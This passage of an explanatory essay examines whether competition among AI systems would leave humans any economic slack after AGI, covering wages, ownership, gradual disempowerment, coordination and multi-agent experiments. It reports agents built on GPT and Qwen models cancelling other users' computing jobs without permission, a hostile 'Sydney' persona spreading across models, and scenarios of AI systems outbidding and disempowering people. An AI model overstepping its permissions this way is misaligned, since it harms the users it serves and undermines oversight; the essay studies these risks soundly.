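where H is the number of workers, K is capital, and a, b and c add up to 1. If AI systems can do every job, each new copy is one more worker. Suppose that workers and capital both multiply a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same. Wages then change by a factor of 1000^(−c), so they halve if c is 0.1. They fall faster if capital cannot keep up. With a at 0.6, ten times as many workers using the same capital and land earn 60% less each.

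These falls are small enough for better technology to outweigh them, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years after AGI arrives. AI systems would help to build factories and do research. But when technology nears its physical limits, adding workers to the same land will lower wages, as it did for farmers.

A preindustrial farmer's wage had a floor, because when wages fell below subsistence, the population shrank and the scarcity of labor pushed wages back up. Human wages would have no such floor if AI systems could do the same work more cheaply. Even if people starved, owners would run more copies of the AI systems, and the wage would stay near the cost of running one copy. Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that within 20 years human wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two-in-three chance that they will within 100 years.

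Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, because even a worker who is better at every job gains by leaving some jobs to others. Barnett answers that this guarantees people a job but not a wage that buys enough food. A 2026 essay, *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, adds that the argument relies on the better worker being unable to do two jobs at once. An AI system that can start another copy of itself to do the second job gives up only the cost of running the copy.

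People could still live well without wages. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much richer, because they would live on investments, property and government payments. (The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a stake in this future.) They compare humanity's position with that of Qatar's citizens, who live in a country where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce. Citizens there can retire at 50, with pensions of at least $5,700 a month. They calculate that if output in the United States rose tenfold and tax revenue rose with it, the government could pay everyone aged 18 or over more than $150,000 a year.

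People would then be like the landlords in the Malthusian model. Total rent rises with the number of workers, so if the number of AI copies grew eightfold a year at a steady wage, total rent would also grow eightfold a year. Even a small share of that rent could support much art and leisure. Of the sources of preindustrial slack, income from ownership looks the most likely to grow with AI.

But many people own nothing that would pay such a rent. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that about 42% owned no shares in 2022. The Gini coefficient for wealth in the United States is 0.75, compared with 0.42 for income before redistribution. If all income came from wealth and everyone earned the same return, income would be about as unequal as wealth is now, and more unequal than it is estimated to have been in New Spain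 around 1790. Barnett and colleagues accept that people without capital could be in danger, but think the danger is small in rich democracies, where social spending has grown from under 10% of output in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% now.

Trammell also expects the owners who save most to end up with nearly everything. If two families start with equal wealth and earn 20% a year on their investments, and one spends a tenth of its income while the other spends nothing, the spending family will have half as much wealth as the other after about 35 years. Both families become much richer, so the spenders may not mind unless both want the same land. This kind of selection among owners would need no births or deaths and would work far faster than selection among farming households did.

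### Whether people could keep what they own

Legal ownership may not be enough to protect this income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people reasonably well because they needed people's participation. Labour has received about 60% of American output for over a century, so firms have had to produce what workers want to buy. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. If AI systems can do all of this, governments have much less reason to keep citizens satisfied, and citizens lose the power to strike or rebel.

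They think redistribution does not solve the problem, because it makes people depend on the state when the state no longer needs them. Their example is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or other resources instead of taxing its people and can more easily ignore their wishes. Qatar, which gets much of its income from oil and gas, illustrates both their worry and the hope of Barnett and colleagues, because its citizens live very well but have limited power to make the state keep providing for them.

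The losses could be relative or absolute. People might stay rich while AI systems control a growing share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the absolute form, AI systems or the firms that run them would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities. Markets might also stop producing some goods that only people need.

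Many rulers took the German monasteries' land once they could get religious approval elsewhere. People who owned AI hardware would be in a similar position if the state no longer needed anything from them. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* argues more generally that property is often an entry in a database and that its value depends entirely on the state's willingness to enforce it.

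The case against this pessimism is that governments already support many people whose work they hardly need. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that every developed country makes large payments to the elderly and the disabled. Rich people keep paying for this partly because each of them would be punished for refusing, by courts that the others fund. In principle such an arrangement could last indefinitely. But today's pensioners have votes, and most of the workers who support them expect to grow old too. We have no example yet of a country that kept supporting its citizens after nearly all of them stopped being useful to it.

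Trammell and Ho compare ways of giving people some control over capital as well as an income from it. A basic income gives them very little control, a state investment fund gives them more, and shares of their own give them more still. Owners would have the most control if they had switches that could physically shut down their machines, which would let them do something like going on strike. Trammell and Ho do not recommend installing the switches, which could be extremely dangerous, but use them to show that legal ownership differs from actual control.

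### Minds that owners can change

Human needs hardly changed before 1800, and landlords could not remove them to make their ploughmen better workers. AI developers, however, can retrain a system and copy whichever version works best. If removing an interest in music or friendship were profitable, they could do it in weeks. Bostrom describes the extreme case, in which the systems that remain are mindless modules.

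Accurate copying would matter even if nobody edited anything. In the earlier example, the share of musical families settled at 43% because one child in ten ignored what their parents did. If only one copy in a thousand departed from its original, and music reduced the number of descendants by as much as before, the share would settle at about 2%.

Accurate copying could also protect a valued goal. If every copy wants music and none changes, no variant arises that could displace them by using fewer resources. Much therefore depends on what the first widely copied systems want, and on whether anyone later makes different ones.

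Developers also have to sell what they make, so as long as people are the main customers, AI systems that are kind, funny or good company may do better than others. Kulveit and colleagues think many people will turn to AI companions for patience and affection that they cannot easily get from each other. But markets serve whoever has money, so if AI systems came to own capital and spend it on their own goals, as *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* describes as possible, producers would increasingly cater to them.

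People's own tastes might change as well. The essay compares us to a five-year-old among adults, who can change what the child wants by persuasion, by arranging new experiences or by knowing more. Laws limit how adults may use this power. People might need similar protection from AI systems that understood them much better than they understood themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about culture. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, which limited how much they could harm people, since a society badly weakened by its customs tended to lose out to others. This limit disappears if AI systems can pass ideas to each other. An early example is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it so widely that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring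 it out in systems from other companies.

Human culture might still flourish even if it had little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. People in this position have slack as long as the more powerful society leaves them enough land and income.

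### When coordination would help

Farmers could make each other observe holidays, and AI systems might be better than farmers at making and keeping agreements. This would help with only some kinds of competition.

Agreements help when competition leaves everyone worse off, because everyone then has a reason to support a limit on it. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals. Two civilisations racing to settle distant galaxies might burn most of the resources they were racing for, so both would prefer to go slower. More advanced AI systems might be able to prove to each other that they will keep a promise, which rival kings could seldom do.

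Even without an agreement, agents with good values might do as well as their rivals by copying their strategies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. For example, an agent that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and one that wants to fill it with paper clips both first need energy, machines and security. They can therefore behave identically until the competition is over, then use their resources differently.

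Preindustrial farmers could seldom give up pleasures while they competed and enjoy them afterwards. A family that gave up feasts to keep pace with thriftier neighbours would have had to go without them for as long as the neighbours did, and nobody alive at the start would have enjoyed the result. An AI system or a fund that lasts indefinitely can wait, but this works only if it keeps its original aims and the competition eventually ends.

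The assumption fails if a rival gains from doing something that good agents cannot accept, such as lying, stealing, or making minds work in misery. Good agents might also have to protect fragile human bodies, stop to think about what they are doing, or make sure that their successors share their values. A rival that cared about none of these things would not have to spend resources on them.

The hardest case is an agent that wants only to expand, sometimes called a locust. A locust arriving in a new galaxy might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted paper clips would refuse, because it needs the matter, and might sign a treaty against such waste. A locust has no reason to sign, since the treaty would limit the only thing it wants. The only remedies are to prevent anyone from making locusts or to stop them while they are weak. That could require strict limits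 on reproduction, settlement and weapons, enforced by an authority powerful enough to become a tyranny.

A world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds, because they would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships, solve new problems and fight clever rivals. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, they would be conscious too. They might also keep evolving into new forms instead of covering the universe with copies of a single design. It is harder to believe that their lives would have much beauty, since few people find missiles beautiful even though they work very well. It is also harder to believe that they would have much pleasure, or any kindness towards the weak.

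Locusts would also matter less if defending territory took few resources. Distances in space are so large that whoever reaches a star first might be able to hold it with a small part of its output, while an attacker would have to send far more. One optimistic estimate puts the chance of this at 80%, which would mean that leaving locusts alone loses about a fifth of the future's value on average. Anyone who can defend a territory with 5% of its output has slack in the other 95%, just as a lord behind good walls had resources left to build a chapel. But nobody has experience of such wars. The most efficient structures in space might be easy targets, and a weapon that destroyed everything in its path would remove the advantage of arriving first.

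### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test how current AI agents share scarce resources. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single agent serve everyone, across five models and 77 scenarios. In one setting, four to sixteen researchers needed to run computing jobs overnight, but their shared budget could not pay for every job, so the agents had to work out which jobs mattered most.

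| Share of the best possible result | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not | 7% | 2% |

Larger groups did worse, partly because most of their members did nothing. When groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model Qwen cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times a night. Opus 5 agents never did.

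Simple rules often repaired the damage. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when the agents were told to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call. A single agent without these instructions succeeded 84.3% of the time. Appointing a leader helped in the computing task. This is some evidence that AI groups, like villages, can benefit from shared rules, though here the experimenters supplied the rules and the agents followed them without enforcement.

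Similar agents also tend to make the same mistake together. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. When the agents were also warned that others might follow the tip, they crowded onto one road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all get stuck on one road. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44.

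*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a related failure in groups of nine agents that had to divide requests between two services. The agents left some capacity unused even after seeing records of what had succeeded. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the loss. In two of the models, giving the whole group the same number led to markedly different results from giving each agent its own, although the agents chose each service about as often in both cases. The improvement came from variety within the group, which a village of farmers had naturally.

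None of this waste is slack. Computing budget that expires unused at dawn produces nothing that anyone values, and an agent stuck in traffic gains nothing from the delay. The experiments show that AI agents can compete badly, but not that they are free not to compete.

The experiments are also very weak evidence about long-run selection. The agents worked for a simulated night or morning on goals that the experimenters had given them, and their performance did not affect whether they were copied or removed. If it had, an agent that left the crowded road would have had a large advantage, and its descendants might soon have filled the other road. Selection might also have spread interference between agents, which would have been worse. In the computing task, the total result was usually better on nights when agents interfered with each other's jobs than on other nights in the same scenario.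 The interference may not have caused the improvement, but a company that copied the agents from its most productive groups could easily have ended up with more interference.

A better test would let agents earn computing time, give them a habit that uses some of it for no practical benefit, and make more copies of the agents that earned most. If copying were exact and the habit used a tenth of what each agent earned, the model predicts that the habit would become clearly less common within a few dozen doublings of the population. If it lasted much longer, something would be protecting it from selection.

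### What survivors see when they look back

Bostrom gives a reason not to take much comfort from the past. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before intelligent beings evolve. Intelligent beings on the remaining planets would still look back on a long record of success, as we do. We would see such a record whether life usually succeeds or almost always fails, so the record cannot help us decide which is true.

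The historical evidence this weakens most is Millidge's point that competition produced creatures who love their friends. Even if competition almost always led to something mindless, anyone who asked about it would belong to one of the exceptions, because asking requires a mind.

Written history also has a selection effect, though a weaker one, because an empire that lasted for centuries left more records than a kingdom its neighbours soon destroyed. But historians could still exist in a world where farmers had long ago given up cathedrals and feast days, so the survival of these things is evidence about competition among farmers. That evidence comes from a single planet, where all the competitors had human minds.
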